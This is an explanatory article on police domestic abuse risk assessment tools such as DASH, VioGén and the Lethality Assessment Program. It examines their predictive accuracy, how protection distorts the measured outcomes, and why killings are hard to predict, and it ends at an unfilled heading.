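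Using police records also avoids the problems of interviewing victims. Officers put the DASH questions to someone who may have been hit an hour earlier, may not trust the police and may fear what her partner will do if she talks. Turner and colleagues could check one answer, whether the abuser had ever been in trouble with the police, against the force's records. He had a record in 52% of cases where the answer was "no" and 76% where it was "not known". Police policy already required officers to check those records.

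Officers then have to combine the answers in their heads. Grogger and colleagues note that no officer in their data had handled more than 282 domestic abuse calls, while the models drew on tens of thousands with known outcomes. Officers also rarely find out what happened afterwards. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) quotes research in three forces which found that very few officers could remember any training on risk assessment and that they received little feedback.

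However, part of the records' advantage may come from how researchers measure success, because they count a repeat attack only if the police recorded it. A woman who has called the police eight times is more likely than most to call again, so the next attack on her is more likely to be recorded. If a woman's partner stops her from using the phone, the attacks on her don't appear in the data, either as history or as repeats. Records are also of little use when a couple first comes to police attention, because the files hold nothing about the two of them together. These first calls made up 44% of the Manchester calls.

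### What an AUC of 0.65 means for a police force

In a 2024 summary, Grogger wrote that the random forest built on police records had an AUC of up to 0.64 and missed 24% of serious cases. These figures match the 15-to-1 row of the table, where the AUC is 0.648.

Greater Manchester Police received about 38,000 calls of this kind a year. A random forest that flags 52% of them produces about 20,000 flags a year. Roughly five in six of those flags are wrong, and the forest still misses a quarter of the serious cases. No force could arrange intensive protection for 20,000 victims a year. If a force limits the flags to a number it can handle, the share of serious cases missed rises back to three in four.

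Predictions improve when models use more detailed records. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022) used the data from the unnamed force again, but chose one incident at random for each couple so that the sample included people the police already knew. They added up to ten years of criminal history, the time since the man's last domestic incident, and facts about the neighbourhood. The model's AUC for partners reached 0.748, against 0.567 for the officers' grades, and removing every DASH variable lowered the model's AUC by 0.0001. The most useful predictor was how recently the man had last been reported for domestic abuse. When the model flagged the same share of victims as the officers, about 4%, it identified 19% of those who later suffered serious harm, while the officers identified 3.7%.

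That is five times as many, but it still leaves four out of five unflagged. Serious harm followed only 3.6% of the incidents, and the model could rarely predict it with confidence. It gave 1.5% of the victims a risk above 16%, and 0.2% a risk above 30%. The probabilities were well calibrated, so the uncertainty in the predictions was justified.

Grogger and colleagues therefore suggest using such a model at the call centre to pick out calls that are unlikely to lead to serious violence. Staff would then have more time to question the remaining callers, much as doctors follow a cheap screening test with a more precise one. This plan needs a good follow-up test, but when the researchers used the DASH questions as the follow-up, the model picked out very few cases.

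### ODARA, the Danger Assessment and VioGén

A 2013 review by Jill Messing and Jonel Thaller, which Grogger and colleagues cite, reports average AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.67 for ODARA, the Danger Assessment and two similar North American tools. Turner and colleagues describe ODARA's accuracy as moderate and that of most of the others as small, which suggests that ODARA is near the top of that range. On these figures, DASH predicts less accurately than the North American tools, and a model using police records predicts about as accurately as the best of them or better.

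The comparison is loose. The ODARA designers followed men already known to police for assaulting a partner and counted new assaults over about five years. The DASH studies included calls about arguments in which nobody was hurt, and counted only serious offences within one year. The Danger Assessment is meant to estimate the risk that a victim will be killed, but the review compares how well the tools predict repeat violence.

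The mix of cases affects the AUC because it is easier to tell a shouting match from a strangling than to rank a group of men who have all strangled someone. The base rate affects how often flags are right, as the two DASH studies show. Officers' high grades were right about twice as often in Manchester as in the unnamed force, mostly because Manchester had a higher base rate. The Manchester officers were slightly worse at ranking cases, as measured by AUC.

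Most tests of the North American tools came from their developers and covered 500 to 2,000 offenders, most of them white men. ODARA is one of the few tools that its developers also tested on a separate sample. Items chosen because they predict reoffending well in one group of men usually predict it less well in the next, so results not checked on a separate sample are probably too favourable.

VioGén is the hardest of the tools to place on this scale. Eticas, its outside auditor, had no case data from which to calculate an AUC. Any figure would also describe women whom the police were already partly protecting. Officers reassess VioGén levels at fixed intervals, so a test over a full year would judge the levels over a longer period than they are meant to cover. There is one hint that questions can work better in Spain than in Britain. Turner and colleagues report that the victim's pregnancy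 was the most useful variable in similar modelling on Spanish police data. In the British model, the question about pregnancy or a recent baby added little to what the records already held. They suspect that the British result has more to do with how officers ask the questions than with the risk factors themselves.

### The British dispute over DASH

These results had little effect on policy until the summer of 2025, when reporters covered them alongside the cases of women who had died. Reuters' *Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) describes the case of Bethany Fields, whose former boyfriend stabbed her to death a month after she reported him to police in northern England. He had threatened to kill her, but the police did not assess her as high risk. The police watchdog found that the officer who assessed her was too inexperienced and lacked supervision. It also criticised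 the form because its third answer, "don't know", makes officers less likely to confirm a possible yes.

The data give the watchdog some support. In Turner's 2019 formula, a "not known" on the question about sexual abuse raised the odds of later serious harm by about two-thirds, while a yes did not raise them. Grogger's team found that a blank answer to the question about strangling was a stronger warning sign than a yes or a no. Victims may well be leaving out the most serious abuse, and an officer who counts yes answers will treat the missing answers as a sign of lower risk.

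Ellen Miller, chief executive of SafeLives, the charity that helped to write DASH, told Reuters that the problem was "police officers' values and behaviours". On 25 August the safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, said, "My instinct is that the tool doesn't work," but added that the country had to make the best of it until she could replace it with something that did (Demony and Tabahriti, 2025, *UK minister says domestic abuse risk assessment tool 'doesn't work'*).

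SafeLives replied the next day. In *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025), the charity asked the government not to scrap a widely used tool without a safe and tested alternative. It wanted a government-led review of the whole response, with money for training, supervision and the meetings where agencies plan protection for high-risk victims. Critics noted that SafeLives sells DASH training and so has an interest in keeping the tool, but Miller said the training was not a major source of income.

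The evidence on whether training would improve officers' predictions is mixed. Officers did worse than a formula using the same answers, and Turner's team found that some officers both predicted better and collected more informative answers, which suggests that interviewing skill matters. But even the formula did poorly, so teaching officers to weigh the existing answers correctly would not be enough. Grogger doubts that training can close the gap between officers and algorithms. He points out that algorithms read chest X-rays better than almost two-thirds of radiologists, who train for eight years or more, while recruits to London's Metropolitan Police spend 16 weeks in the classroom learning every part of the job. He would keep risk assessment, because it can bring help to victims whose cases never reach court, but he would let an algorithm make the prediction.

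In *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), the National Police Chiefs' Council acknowledged the limits of DASH when frontline officers use it and restated that DARA, the College of Policing's newer form, was the recommended tool for them. It argues that DARA's open questions bring out more about coercive control, but gives no figures on how well DARA grades predict later harm. SafeLives objects that DARA is only for the police and does not cover every form of abuse, including honour-based abuse. On AI, the College thinks predictive models could inform decisions, but that existing ones cannot yet replace the interview or wholly replace professional judgement. This fits the evidence better than rejecting the models outright, because a model using records can rank calls more accurately than officers do but can't ask a woman making her first report what has happened to her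 or help her plan where to sleep that night.

The government has not chosen a successor to DASH. In a written answer to Parliament in November 2025, *Gender Based Violence* (Phillips, 2025), the minister acknowledged "challenges in the existing system" and pointed to a new National Centre for Violence Against Women and Girls, which has £13 million of funding. *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (Home Office, 2025), the action plan published that December, commits ministers to review and improve the risk assessments that police use for violence against women. It specifically mentions honour-based abuse, stalking, child victims and teenage relationships. It also promises better training for frontline officers by 2029, and specialists in every force to check risk assessments and advise officers on their way to a call. The plan also commits to spreading data-driven schemes such as the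 Metropolitan Police's V100, which uses analytics to find the men who pose the greatest danger to women. V100 starts from the offender rather than the victim's answers, an approach that the Manchester results tend to support.

In November 2026 the Home Office announced in *Strongest ever protections for domestic abuse victims rolled out* that new domestic abuse protection notices and orders would be available across England and Wales. The orders can impose prohibitions and requirements on an abuser. They give police and courts more ways to act in dangerous cases, but officers still have to recognise those cases first.

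## How protection after a high score affects the measured accuracy

When an officer grades a woman high risk, the protection that follows can change what happens next. Suppose that police patrol her street, a specialist helps her change the locks, and a court orders her former husband to stay away. He doesn't attack her. A researcher who later compares the grades with police records counts a false positive, but the officer may have been right and the protection may have worked. An outcome is censored when nobody can observe it because the decision based on the score changed or prevented it.

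Effective protection after a high score prevents the violence that the tool correctly predicted, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A false alarm can look correct only if protection provokes the man into violence. A test that ignores the effect of protection will therefore tend to make a tool look less accurate than it is.

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can know whether he would have missed a hearing or committed a burglary if released. Leaving jailed defendants out of the accuracy calculation doesn't help much, because judges don't choose them at random. Two men may have the same high score, and the judge may release the one whose employer came to court to speak for him. His record after release is then a poor guide to what the other man would have done. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and researchers who studied bail decisions in New York had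 to work around it.

The usual solutions rely on random assignment. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can compare similar defendants who came before strict and lenient judges. Grogger points out that police forces don't assign officers to incidents at random, so a test of police predictions needs another method.

### A good tool that looks useless

The hypothetical tool described earlier flags 200 of 1,000 reports as high risk. If police do not act on the flags, 60 of the flagged women and 40 of the others are attacked again. The table shows what a researcher would measure if protection prevented half, four-fifths or all of the 60 attacks on flagged women.

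| | No protection | Half prevented | Four-fifths prevented | All prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on flagged women | 60 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Attacks on other women | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Flags that look right | 30% | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| Measured false negative rate | 40% | 57% | 77% | 100% |
| Measured false positive rate | 15.6% | 18.3% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Measured AUC | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

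The AUC starts at 0.72 instead of the earlier 0.78 because it uses only the flag, not the full score. The tool and the women are the same in every column. When protection prevents four-fifths of the attacks, the police have saved 48 women from attack, and the tool appears little better than chance. If protection never failed, the tool would appear worse than chance.

The same distortion can affect any formula that researchers fit to the records. If police protect every woman whose partner has used a weapon, and the protection works, the records will show few repeat attacks after weapon use, and weapon use will lower the predicted risk in the fitted formula.

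### Whether this rescues DASH

The AUC of the Manchester officers' high grades was 0.515, almost the same as the invented tool's AUC when protection prevents four-fifths of the attacks. A defender of DASH could therefore argue that the officers predict well, and that their AUC is low because the help that follows a high grade prevents many of the attacks they predict.

Protection after a high grade can explain only part of the officers' low measured accuracy in the Manchester data. In the test sample, 1,917 calls led to serious repeat violence, and officers had graded only 215 of them high. The other 1,702 did not lead to the protection that follows a high grade, so correcting for its effect cannot remove those misses. If protection halves the risk, then without it 430 of the 1,380 high grades would have led to serious violence, instead of 215. The officers would still have missed 80% of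 the serious cases, and their AUC would rise only to about 0.57. Even if every woman with a high grade would have suffered serious violence without protection, which is hardly believable, the officers would have missed 55% of the serious cases.

Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, used a two-step method to try to measure the distortion instead of only limiting it. In 2024, Grogger described an earlier stage of the work, which used about 154,000 Manchester incidents.

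The first step uses a causal forest to estimate how much protection changed the risk in each case. A causal forest groups cases by how much protection seems to help, whereas a random forest groups them by how often violence follows. Within each group, it compares protected and unprotected cases. It uses one random part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate the effect of protection in each group, so chance patterns that shaped the groups don't bias the estimates.

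The second step uses the estimated effect of protection to calculate what would have happened without it. In an invented example, 12 of 100 similar women with high grades are attacked again, and the forest estimates that protection lowered their risk by eight percentage points. Without protection, 20 would have been attacked again. About eight of the 88 women who escaped violence therefore had correct high grades, so each of the 88 has roughly a 9% chance of having been graded correctly. For women without a high grade, the recorded outcome needs no adjustment.

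Grogger and his co-authors applied the correction to officers with at least 100 cases each so that they could measure individual skill. As expected, the corrected results showed more correct warnings and fewer false alarms, but the officers' skill was still fairly low. In the 2026 paper, Grogger and colleagues report that performance remains low after the correction and is in some cases worse than chance.

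The size of the correction depends on how much violence the protection prevented. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023), by several members of the same team, had already estimated this effect and found that it was close to zero on average. If that estimate is right, the correction would raise measured accuracy only slightly. DASH's defenders can claim that the officers' grades are more accurate than they look only if the help that follows a high grade prevents a lot of violence.

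### How officers go wrong

To find out why officers predict badly, Grogger and his co-authors fitted two regressions to the DASH answers and police records. The first predicted whether the officer gave a high grade, and the second predicted whether serious violence would have followed without protection. Officers give too much weight to any fact that counts for more in the first regression than in the second.

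Officers overweighted the most alarming facts the most. A threat to kill the victim raised the chance of a high grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the chance of serious repeat violence. The gap was 9.2 points for threats to the children and 8.4 for an injury to the victim. Drawing on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Grogger argues that people judge by what comes most readily to mind, and that a threat to kill someone stands out to police officers because their job is to prevent attacks on people.

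Officers have a partial defence, because the researchers' outcome puts a black eye and an attempted murder in the same category. Only about 1% of the Manchester cases involved the most serious class of assault. An officer who gives a high grade after a death threat may be judging the risk of a killing, which this outcome can hardly measure.

The second error is to overrate a rare sign because it seems typical of dangerous men. Tversky and Kahneman called this representativeness. People notice that the sign is more common among dangerous men than among others, but forget how few dangerous men show it. Suppose that 10% of men who attack again had breached a court order, compared with 5% of the others. If 12% of all the men attack again, about 21% of those with a breach will do so. A breach is therefore a real warning, but nine in ten of the men who attack again will have no breach on file.

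In the Manchester data, the rare signs that were more common in repeat cases included strangling, the use of a weapon, a breach of a court order, and a victim who was isolated or depressed. Each made a high grade more likely. The man's problems with drink, drugs or mental health and previous trouble with the police were also more common in repeat cases, and each appeared in more than 37% of all cases, but neither affected the officers' grades. Grogger singles out drink and drugs, which are involved in nearly 40% of incidents and predict repeat violence. Because the grades do not reflect them, many women at risk get no protection. Black and colleagues, using separate records of each incident, found that a high grade was more likely if the man had taken drugs but less likely if he had been drinking.

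Some of the inaccuracy comes from the form itself. Nearly every yes answer made a high grade more likely, as the wording of the questions suggests it should. But for 13 of the questions, a yes was associated with less repeat violence after the researchers controlled for the other factors. Grogger attributes this to either the design of the questions or the lack of feedback to officers.

Some high grades also came from rules rather than predictions. Black and colleagues cite British research reporting that a high grade in the past year should lead automatically to another one, and that early guidance recommended an automatic high grade for 14 or more yes answers. In Manchester, a high grade in the past year and 14 or more yes answers both strongly predicted the grade. An officer who follows the first rule repeats any mistake in the earlier grade.

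In the 2026 paper, Grogger and colleagues add that officers seem to sort cases into types and attend to only some of the facts. They also find that more skilled officers use information the questionnaire leaves out to improve their predictions, while less skilled officers use it in ways that make their predictions worse. Telling every officer to use professional judgement, as DASH does, therefore helps some victims and harms others.

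### Whether protection after a high grade works

Black and colleagues studied 154,102 Manchester incidents between April 2014 and July 2018 to test whether the multi-agency safety meeting that follows a high grade prevents violence. They also compared the meeting with charging the man with a crime. Serious repeat violence, defined as in the earlier Manchester study, followed 13% of incidents.

Serious violence followed 16.5% of cases graded high and 12.6% of other cases. Officers are meant to give high grades to women in more danger, so the two groups differed from the start, and the higher rate does not show that protection is harmful.

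To correct for the effect of protection, the researchers estimated each case's chance of getting a high grade from about 80 variables. These covered the incident, the couple's history, the man's record, the number of yes answers on the DASH form and how often the officer gave high grades. The researchers then compared women who had high grades with women who didn't, giving more weight to women in the second group who had been likely to get one. A woman in that group with a 50% chance of a high grade counts as one case, while a woman with a 10% chance counts as one-ninth of a case because her outcome is weaker evidence of what would have happened to the high-risk group without protection. They used the same method for charges.

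| Police decision | Raw difference in repeat violence | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| High grade | +3.8 points | −0.3 to −0.6 points |
| Charge | −2.0 points | −4.9 to −5.9 points |
| High grade without a charge | – | +1.6 points |
| Charge without a high grade | – | −4.5 points |
| Both | – | −5.4 points |

Black and colleagues found that charging the man reduced serious repeat violence by about five percentage points, or almost 40%. The effect of a high risk grade was too small to distinguish from zero, and they could rule out an effect even half as large as that of a charge.

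The estimates assume conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same recorded variables, the police decision is unrelated to anything else that affects later violence. Researchers cannot confirm this, because they cannot see what would have happened to the same woman after the opposite decision.

The assumption is open to doubt for high grades because skilled officers may notice real signs of danger that the form misses, as the 2026 paper suggests. If so, they give high grades to women who are in more danger than the data show, which makes protection look less useful than it is. Less skilled officers bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and the police records that the researchers used may capture some of what the form misses, so the overall bias is uncertain. The estimate for a high grade without a charge is positive and statistically significant, which seems to reflect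 this problem, since it is more plausible that officers had noticed danger missing from the data than that a safety meeting causes violence.

For charges, the bias could run the other way. Police are more likely to charge a man when the victim will make a formal statement, and a woman who does so may also be about to leave him. Some of the violence that charges seem to prevent might have stopped without them.

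Black and colleagues checked two other explanations for the effect of charges. English police can hold a suspect for up to 96 hours before charging him, so the researchers left out the first days after the incident, and the estimate hardly changed. They also tested whether charges simply frighten victims out of calling the police again. If so, the fall should have been largest in cases the victim had reported herself, but it was 4.8 points in those cases and 5.9 points in cases somebody else had reported. They had no data on sentences, so they could not separate the effect of deterrence from the effect of men going to prison.

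A separate study with a different design supports the finding that police action against the man works. In *Deterrence or Backlash?*, Amaral, Dahl and colleagues used more than 124,000 emergency calls in the West Midlands, another English police area. Some officers arrest suspects much more readily than others, and the researchers argue that call handlers' choice of officer is as good as random once certain facts about the call are held constant. Comparing cases by the officer who attended, they found that an arrest reduced domestic violence calls over the following year by 51%. This method doesn't depend on having a record of everything the officer saw.

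American evidence on arrest is less consistent. In a Minneapolis experiment in the early 1980s that randomly assigned the police response, police recorded repeat violence by 13% of the men in the arrest group and 26% in the baseline group. Of five follow-up experiments, two found no reduction, and three found that arrest made some men more violent.

The effect of charges in Manchester also varied widely between cases. Charges reduced serious violence least, by one or two points, when the DASH form had fewer than seven yes answers and the man had faced no more than one accusation of crime in the previous two years. The reduction was largest when the form had seven or more yes answers and the man had faced more than one accusation of domestic crime. In that group it was 13 points in the data used to find the groups and 18.5 points in data that the researchers had set aside. DASH answers may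 therefore help police decide which investigations to put the most work into, even when they predict violence poorly.

Black and colleagues calculate that charging 35% of recorded domestic crimes instead of 30%, and using these criteria to choose which ones, would more than double the average reduction in violence. They call this an upper limit, because the law allows a charge only if there is enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction.

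They found no such pattern for high grades. They grouped the cases by how much the safety process seemed to help, then repeated the exercise on the data they had set aside. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.08, compared with 0.93 for charges. Case-by-case estimates of the effect of protection may therefore be mostly noise, which weakens any reconstruction of outcomes that relies on them. The limits calculated from the 1,702 missed cases don't depend on these estimates.

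The meeting can arrange a place in a refuge, help with a court order, new housing or counselling, but the researchers had no record of which women received what. Their estimate is an average over everything that follows a high grade, including cases in which very little followed, so these results do not show that every form of help is useless.

### The Lethality Assessment Program

In the United States, the Lethality Assessment Program offers help much sooner. The officer at the scene asks the woman 11 questions, called the Lethality Screen, which come from Jacquelyn Campbell's longer Danger Assessment. If her answers indicate high danger, or the officer believes she is in danger anyway, the officer tells her she is at risk of being killed, phones a domestic violence hotline, and offers her the phone. The advocate helps her plan for the next few hours and encourages her to come in for further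 help.

Messing, Campbell and colleagues (2015), in *The Oklahoma Lethality Assessment Study*, tested the programme in seven police areas. They thought it unethical to withhold help from high-risk women at random, so they interviewed one group before the programme began and another afterwards. The comparison group was 342 women who had received the ordinary police response and whose answers put them at high risk. After the programme started, officers identified 563 women as high risk, and 347 of them agreed to speak to the advocate. The researchers interviewed the women again about seven months later.

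Women who had spoken to an advocate did more to protect themselves. Soon after the police visit, 31% had used domestic violence services, compared with 22% of the comparison group. By the second interview, 34% had obtained a protection order, compared with 24%.

The researchers also scored the violence each woman reported, giving more points to severe and frequent attacks. Scores fell in both groups, but when the researchers matched similar women, scores fell about 17 points more among those who had spoken to an advocate. Two beatings, two punches and a slap would make roughly the same difference. Among all women whom officers identified as high risk, including those who refused the call, the difference was about 13 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 25 points.

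The study's weakest point is the number of women it lost. Researchers could not reach about half of the women whom police referred after the programme began, and about 40% of those they interviewed had dropped out by the second interview. Women who had gone into shelters usually could not be reached. If the women in most danger were lost more often from one group than from the other, the comparison is biased in an unknown direction. Black and colleagues think the losses make it difficult to draw any conclusion. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* classes the study as rigorous and the programme as effective. The losses justify more caution, although the rise in protection orders and use of services is what one would expect if the phone call worked.

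The benefit, if it is real, owes little to accurate prediction. The Lethality Screen identified about 93% of the women who went on to suffer severe violence, but it rated only about 21% of those who didn't as lower risk. In the comparison group, 79% of the women counted as high risk. The programme comes close to offering everyone a phone call, which is sensible when a call takes little time. The Maryland Network Against Domestic Violence, which developed the programme, makes this argument in *Effectiveness of the Lethality Assessment Program* (2022). A British safety meeting takes up several agencies' time, so the police can't offer one as freely.

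The evidence on killings comes from Maryland, where police agencies adopted the programme at different times. *Can domestic violence victim screening and active safety counseling save lives?* (Koppa, 2016) uses FBI homicide records from 2000 to 2011 to compare the change in killings at agencies that had adopted the programme with the change over the same years at agencies that hadn't yet. It finds that the programme reduced killings of women by men by 35% to 45%. The published version, *Can information save lives?* (Koppa, 2024), also finds a significant fall, concentrated among girlfriends. Koppa attributes it to women learning how much danger they were in and taking precautions.

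Koppa's design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. Koppa found that early and late adopters had similar rates of killings of women before the programme began. The programme also had no effect on killings of men, which should have fallen too if Maryland had become safer overall.

Still, the effect is surprisingly large. The outcome includes women killed by strangers and acquaintances, whom the programme was not designed to help, and the programme reaches only women who come into contact with the police. The Maryland Network cites research in which almost a third of women killed by a partner had contacted the police in the year before, and Messing and colleagues cite a figure of 56%. Even if the programme had saved all of these women, partner killings would have fallen by 56% at most, and killings by all men by less. A fall of 35% to 45% would mean that the programme prevented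 most of the deaths it could have, after a phone call that only about half of high-risk women in Maryland accepted in 2012, so the true effect is probably smaller.

The Maryland and Oklahoma results also differ on less serious violence. *Lethality Assessment Program and Intimate Partner Violence* (Rodriguez-Planas, Roff and Zheng, 2025) reports that Koppa found no effect on non-fatal violence in Maryland, while the Oklahoma women reported less of it. Police figures could hide a real fall if women who have spoken to an advocate report more of the continuing violence to the police. The Oklahoma researchers avoided that problem by asking the women directly.

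## Why killings are hard to predict

The tools described so far mostly estimate the chance of another assault. Public debate about them usually starts from a killing, which is hundreds of times rarer. A tool that ranks cases reasonably well by risk of assault can still be almost useless for identifying the few women whose partners will kill them.

### Lobna Hemid and Lina

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband, Bouthaer el Banaisati, beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer entered the answers to VioGén's 35 questions, and the software rated the risk low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. El Banaisati spent that night in custody and was released the next day.

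A few days later Hemid won a restraining order. According to family and friends, her husband largely ignored it, moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and says he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the beating, el Banaisati stabbed her to death and then killed himself.

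The New York Times found in 2024 that Hemid had been tired during the interview and wanted to go home. It also found that the police had not interviewed the neighbours who heard her screams or the staff at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble. The police have not released the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether fuller answers would have raised the score.

The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes the second case. In January 2025 Lina told police in Benalmádena, Spain, that her former partner was threatening her. That day he had allegedly raised his hand as if to hit her. VioGén rated the risk medium, which gave the police 30 days to follow up. A specialist court in Málaga refused her request for an order to keep him away from her and out of her home. Three weeks later he allegedly let himself into her home with his key,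 and Lina died in a fire there. Police arrested him.

VioGén rated Lina's case medium risk, which put it in about the top sixth of active cases. The measures attached to that level were light, and the court did not grant the protection order she had asked for. Another Málaga judge, Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, told the BBC that an order requires evidence of a crime and a threat of serious danger, and that VioGén is one of several things she uses to judge the danger. How much the rating influenced the court's decision in Lina's case is not public.

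### The Spanish figures

By mid-2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén since 2007. The Interior Ministry put that at about 0.03% of 814,000 reported victims. Over the same period, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain in total. No tool that starts from a police report could have helped the other three-quarters, who the ministry says had never been in the system.

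Further harm short of killing is common. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk (a level abolished in 2025) and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again. Repeat attacks occur in about 15% of all cases, down from 40% when the system began. The figures have no stated follow-up period, but they suggest that women rated "low" have faced close to the average risk among women who report violence, although most people would take "low" to mean below average.

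The ministry refused to disclose how VioGén had rated the 247 women. The New York Times instead used reports from a Spanish judicial agency, which gave the ratings of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk.

Women rated below medium risk made up 56% of the deaths, but they also made up 83% of all active cases in 2024. The other 17% of cases, rated medium or above, accounted for 44% of the deaths. Taken at face value, these women's risk of being killed was nearly four times that of the women rated lower. The comparison is rough because police lower many ratings as cases go quiet, which exaggerates the difference, while protection for the higher-rated women hides some of it.

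The ministry objects to judging VioGén by the risk ratings of women who were later killed, because some were killed more than a year after their first assessment and others by a different partner. It makes a similar complaint about Eticas, which counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 after reporting abuse. Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of research on gender violence, asked how anyone could interpret such cases without the data. The objection is fair, but the ministry has the data and could settle the matter by publishing the ratings and dates without names.

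*VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that partners or former partners killed 47 women in Spain in 2026, as of 23 November. Thirteen of the women had reported abuse, and eight had restraining orders in force when they died. On 31 October the police were following 106,992 active cases, about 2,200 more than a year earlier, and rated 1,046 of them high or extreme risk.

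### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose police assess 100,000 women, and partners will kill 10 of them within a year. A tool flags 8 of those 10, but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest, or 9,999 women. This tool would perform very well by the standards of the field. Its AUC would be at least 0.85, compared with 0.748 for the best model in the British studies.

It flags 10,007 women. Eight of them would die, or one in about 1,250. The other 9,999 are false alarms.

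Guarding all 10,007 women day and night would take about 42,000 officers, because each post needs more than four officers working 40-hour weeks. A force that can guard 300 women has to choose which ones. If it picks at random, it will protect one of the eight about once every four years.

The next table shows how low the false positive rate would have to be for the list to be manageable. The calculation uses the generous assumption that the tool still flags eight of the ten at every setting.

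| False positive rate | Women flagged | Flagged women who would die |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,007 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 1,008 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 44% |

No tool for predicting violence comes near the lower rows of the table. Even a very strong warning sign doesn't help much in predicting a killing. American research behind the Danger Assessment found that women who had left a highly controlling partner were nine times as likely to be killed. Nine times a base rate of 10 in 100,000 is 90 in 100,000, so more than 99.9% of these women would survive the year.

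VioGén labels cases of possible lethal violence "special relevance". On 31 August 2026, 14,046 cases carried this label (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*). These were all 21 extreme-risk cases, 1,110 of the 1,157 high-risk cases and 12,915 of the 16,355 medium-risk cases. A label that covers four-fifths of eligible cases can't do much to identify the worst ones. Even if the cases of all 13 women who had reported abuse and died in 2026 had carried it, that would be about one death for every 1,080 labelled cases.

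Flagging can still be useful, but such a low risk justifies only some responses. Under the rule for choosing a cut-off given earlier, acting on a risk of one in 1,250 makes sense if a missed killing is more than about 1,250 times as bad as a needless intervention. Most people would accept that for a phone call or a new lock. A permanent guard is harder to justify because it takes officers away from other women.

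### Judging a tool after a killing

In the invented example, two of the ten women who die each year had not been flagged, so every year reporters could find two families whom the police had told that the risk was lower. Yet an unflagged woman's risk was one in 45,000, about 1/36 of a flagged woman's. Because most women are in the low-risk group, some deaths will occur in that group however good the tool is.

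A fair test must include the women who survived as well as those who were killed. Researchers would group everyone assessed in a given period by their first rating and compare the rate of killing at each level over the same number of months. If women rated low were killed as often as women rated high, and protection given to those rated high did not explain it, the ratings would be no use for predicting killings. The ratings would also be in doubt if another method used the same information, flagged the same number of women, and identified clearly more of those who were later killed.

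If researchers count only killings, it takes a long time to tell whether a change to a risk assessment system has saved lives. VioGén has averaged about 15 killings a year among the women it assessed, so chance alone would put the total anywhere from 8 to 23 in most years. Even if the 2025 overhaul had prevented a third of the deaths, a single year's total could not show it. Researchers can detect a change sooner by also counting attempted killings and very serious injuries, which are more common and often differ from killings only by luck.

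An individual death can still reveal a fault. If the police failed to interview neighbours who had heard the screams, that was a mistake regardless of the risk score, and it would have been a mistake even if Hemid had lived.

### Deadly violence in the Thames Valley

Sara Thornton, then chief constable of Thames Valley Police in southern England, carried out one of the few studies to start from the most serious attacks. *Police Attempts to Predict Domestic Murder and Serious Assaults* (Thornton, 2017) covers all 118 cases of domestic murder, attempted murder, manslaughter and grievous bodily harm with intent that the force recorded from 2007 to 2009. Thirteen were murders. The cases included violence between relatives, and 51 of the victims were men.

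In 65 of the 118 cases, the police had no record of the victim reporting domestic abuse since 2000. Another 25 victims had been in contact with the police only once. Of the 53 victims with any contact, officers had rated 5 high risk, 21 medium and 21 standard, and 6 had no known rating. Officers had rated 42 of the 47 victims with a known rating, or 89%, below high risk. Manchester officers missed almost exactly the same share of serious cases years later.

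Officers had rated none of the murder victims high risk. The abstract implies that all 13 had been in contact with the police, but according to the detailed results, seven had not. Of the other six, officers had rated one medium risk and five standard risk.

Over the same three years the force gave 2,721 high ratings to 1,745 victims. Five of those victims, about one in 350, later suffered deadly violence. Thornton accepts that safety plans may have prevented some attacks, which the data couldn't show. The high ratings probably carried some information, but not enough to find 13 murders. The force was completing about 31,000 assessments a year by 2009–10. At that pace over all three years, about 3% of assessments would have been rated high, compared with 11% of the rated cases that ended in deadly violence.

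The police often knew the attackers, but not as especially violent men. Thornton compared the 67 male attackers with 150 men arrested for violence of any kind. Both groups averaged about nine earlier arrests. The attackers averaged fewer arrests for violence, 2.5 against 3.8, and were about six years older at the first one. This is some evidence against the idea that domestic killings follow a long escalation in violence, although the comparison group was violent men in general, not men who beat their partners.

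Suicide warnings stood out, appearing in police records for 19% of the deadly group and 6% of the others. Some of the warnings may date from after the attack, since Thornton collected them years later. The force recorded about 49,000 cases of men arrested for violence in those years. Even if every warning had come before the attack, a 6% rate would mean roughly 2,900 warnings among those cases, compared with 13 in the deadly group.

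Thornton attributes part of the failure to how DASH was developed. The warning signs in its predecessor came from a review of 30 murders in London, with no comparison group of abused women who had survived. Pregnancy or a recent birth became a high-risk sign because it featured in two of the 30. Such a review can show what killings have in common, but not whether the same features are just as common in the thousands of abuse cases that don't end in a killing. DASH's designers reply that it is meant to prevent violence, not to predict it. Thornton isn't persuaded, and it is hard to see how officers could choose whom to protect without predicting who is in danger.

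### The Homicide Prediction Project

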